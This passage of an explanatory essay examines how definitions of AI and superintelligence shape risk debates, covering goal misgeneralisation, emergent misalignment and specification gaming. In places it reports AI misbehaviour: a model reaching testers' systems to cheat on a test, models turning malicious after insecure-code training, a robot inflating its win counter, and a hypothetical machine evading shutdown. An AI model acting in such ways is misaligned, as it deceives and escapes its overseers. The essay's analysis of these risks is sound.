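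Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and does not seem to serve a goal. The finding supports the worry that training has effects nobody can foresee more than the worry that a trained system has a hidden goal.

Training can also spread a harmless habit in ways that take months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins often in its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually found that it had been rewarding such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of its uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the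 cause.

Inspecting the training data does not always reveal that a model will become misaligned. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. The last stage of training is not a reliable guide to a model's values either. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on earlier.

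### Which worries would a hand-written system remove?

If a team wrote by hand a program with the same abilities as today's best models, only some of these worries would disappear.

| Worry | Would it apply to the hand-written program? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, if the program could do AI research |
| Instrumental goals | Yes, if it planned its actions to achieve a goal |
| A badly written objective | Yes |
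| Goal misgeneralisation | No, unless it also learned its goals from experience |
| Strange effects of training data | No |
| Opaque internals | Less so, but still to some extent |
| Misuse by criminals | Yes |

The worry about badly written objectives is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralisation, but it can arise without any learning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines *specification gaming* as optimising an explicit measure while violating the spirit of the task. Omohundro imagined a chess robot programmed to maximise a count of its wins, stored in an internal register. The robot can stop playing and just increase the number. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises a broader point of Stuart Russell's, that no objective people write down ever quite captures what they want. The objective could still be wrong in a program written by hand, even though people could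 read it.

The program would not be fully transparent either. Deep Blue's moves came from its search and were not written in advance, and no one could keep track of tens of millions of interacting rules like Cyc's. Omohundro also expected that programmers might leave a system's goals implicit in its algorithms. Still, an engineer could trace a bad decision to particular lines of code, change them, and be reasonably confident of the effect, which would be a considerable improvement on retraining a model to remove an unwanted behavior.

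The distinction currently has little practical effect on worries about the most capable systems, because machine learning is the only known way to build them. Until someone finds another method, anyone worried about superintelligence should also worry about goal misgeneralisation. But someone can worry about goal misgeneralisation without worrying about superintelligence, because a trained system that ranks job applicants can misgeneralise badly while posing no threat to humanity.

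### Harm without human-level AI

Criminals can do a lot of damage with systems that are below human level overall. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

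Speed and low price can make up for a lack of skill. Suppose a human expert breaks into 1 system in 20 and can try ten a day, which makes one break-in every two days. A program that succeeds only once in 1,000 tries is 50 times less reliable, but if it makes 20,000 tries a day, it breaks into 20 systems a day, 40 times as many as the expert.

People who reserve the term "AI" for human-level systems would have to classify these cyberattacks as something other than AI risk, though they could still call them dangerous. Cyberattacks can also do serious damage without machine learning. In 1988, a graduate student's hand-written worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Learned models make today's attacks far more flexible, which is a good reason to pay attention to the method. But a hospital with a disabled network has the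 same problem whether or not the attacker's software used machine learning.

### Does "superintelligence" assume the conclusion?

Vinding objects that many discussions of superintelligence switch between two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean cognitive ability, such as skill at reasoning, or the ability to achieve goals in general. If superintelligence means an overwhelming ability to achieve any goal, it would win a conflict with humanity by definition. But researchers trying to improve machine reasoning are not necessarily trying to build a system with that ability.

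To show the gap, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, and argues that our cars would drive no faster. Most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even brilliant engineers could double their efficiency at most once or twice.

Some definitions of intelligence include the ability to control events. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which it says lets an agent "steer the future". But the chapter also divides an agent's success by the resources it uses, because a gift of ten billion dollars would not make anyone more intelligent. By that definition, a superintelligence with no money, tools or allies might achieve little, so the definition does not settle how powerful it would be.

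In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people owe their power mostly to technology, because our brains have hardly changed since prehistory, and that we can use AI to increase that power. They doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They would therefore put more effort into limiting what AI systems can do in the world than into preventing them from becoming intelligent.

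One reply is that people hand over power voluntarily. Companies give AI agents access to email, code and the internet because agents without access are less useful. Another is that intelligence helps in acquiring power, since someone with only a laptop can gain money and influence through invention or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the step from ability to power needs its own evidence, but that step may be short. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, agree that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

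In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler separates capability from unified agency. He argues that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating, designing circuits or checking code. No single service would need long-term goals. The services could still speed up AI research, so Good's loop would still largely apply. The instrumental-goals argument would apply much less, because resisting a shutdown would do little to help a translation service that finishes each page and stops.

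Critics answer that customers want agents. A person who has to pass work between forty services would pay for one system that did it for them, and such a system needs to keep track of a goal over a long period. Recent products support the critics, since the leading companies now sell agents that work on their own for hours. However, Drexler claimed only that high capability does not require agents, which is consistent with people building them. If he is right, dangerous agency is partly a design choice, and a definition of superintelligence that mentions only performance leaves out whether the system is an agent, which matters for safety.

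### Naming the dangerous abilities instead

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly don't require anyone to decide whether a model is as intelligent as a person. They list particular abilities that could cause severe harm, and the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches each one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

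Governments test models in much the same way. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists areas such as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. Developers also examine some abilities that would matter only if a model were working against them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

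Like a ban based on dangerous capabilities, this approach covers systems that are superhuman in restricted applications but far below human level elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that Susan Schneider calls these savant systems. But a list of abilities has its own gaps.

It covers only dangers that someone has thought of. It can also miss harm that comes from quantity. A threshold based on well-defended targets may not catch a cheap model that breaks into thousands of badly defended ones, which is closer to what happened in autumn 2026. An ability is also different from a tendency. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave malicious advice that it had presumably been able to give all along. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model that tried to cheat on an accidentally impossible test by reaching the testers' own systems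 from an outside service. A cyber threshold measures only whether a model could do this, so its tendency to do it has to be tested separately.

Some effects of AI also depend more on the breadth of its abilities than on any dangerous skill. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, accepts that there is no single human level but keeps rough levels because they mark points at which AI would affect society differently. A system that could do nearly all office work better and more cheaply than people would transform the economy even if it could not design a weapon or break into a bank, so a list of dangerous abilities could omit it.

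### An argument between two people who agree on the facts

Suppose a hospital uses a trained program to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Ruth, who calls any machine-learned software AI, says that AI is already endangering patients. Daniel, who uses the term only for machines at least as capable as people, replies that AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't be endangering anyone. Ruth thinks he is ignoring the evidence, while he thinks she is too influenced by science fiction.

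Yet they agree about everything in the case. The program is worse than an experienced nurse, it sometimes puts urgent cases at the back of the queue, and its developers can't explain why. Their disagreement is like the one between Albert and Barry in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, while Barry uses it to mean an experience in somebody's head. The chapter recommends dropping the disputed word and describing what one means by it.

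Ruth and Daniel try this. Ruth asks whether the program puts patients at risk, and Daniel says of course it does. Then he asks whether a machine that outperformed every doctor, engineer and general would be hard to switch off. Ruth says no, because people would control its electricity supply. Daniel thinks it would have found a way around that before anyone tried to switch it off. They now have a real disagreement about what such a machine could do and would try to do, which neither of them had mentioned while arguing about whether AI exists.
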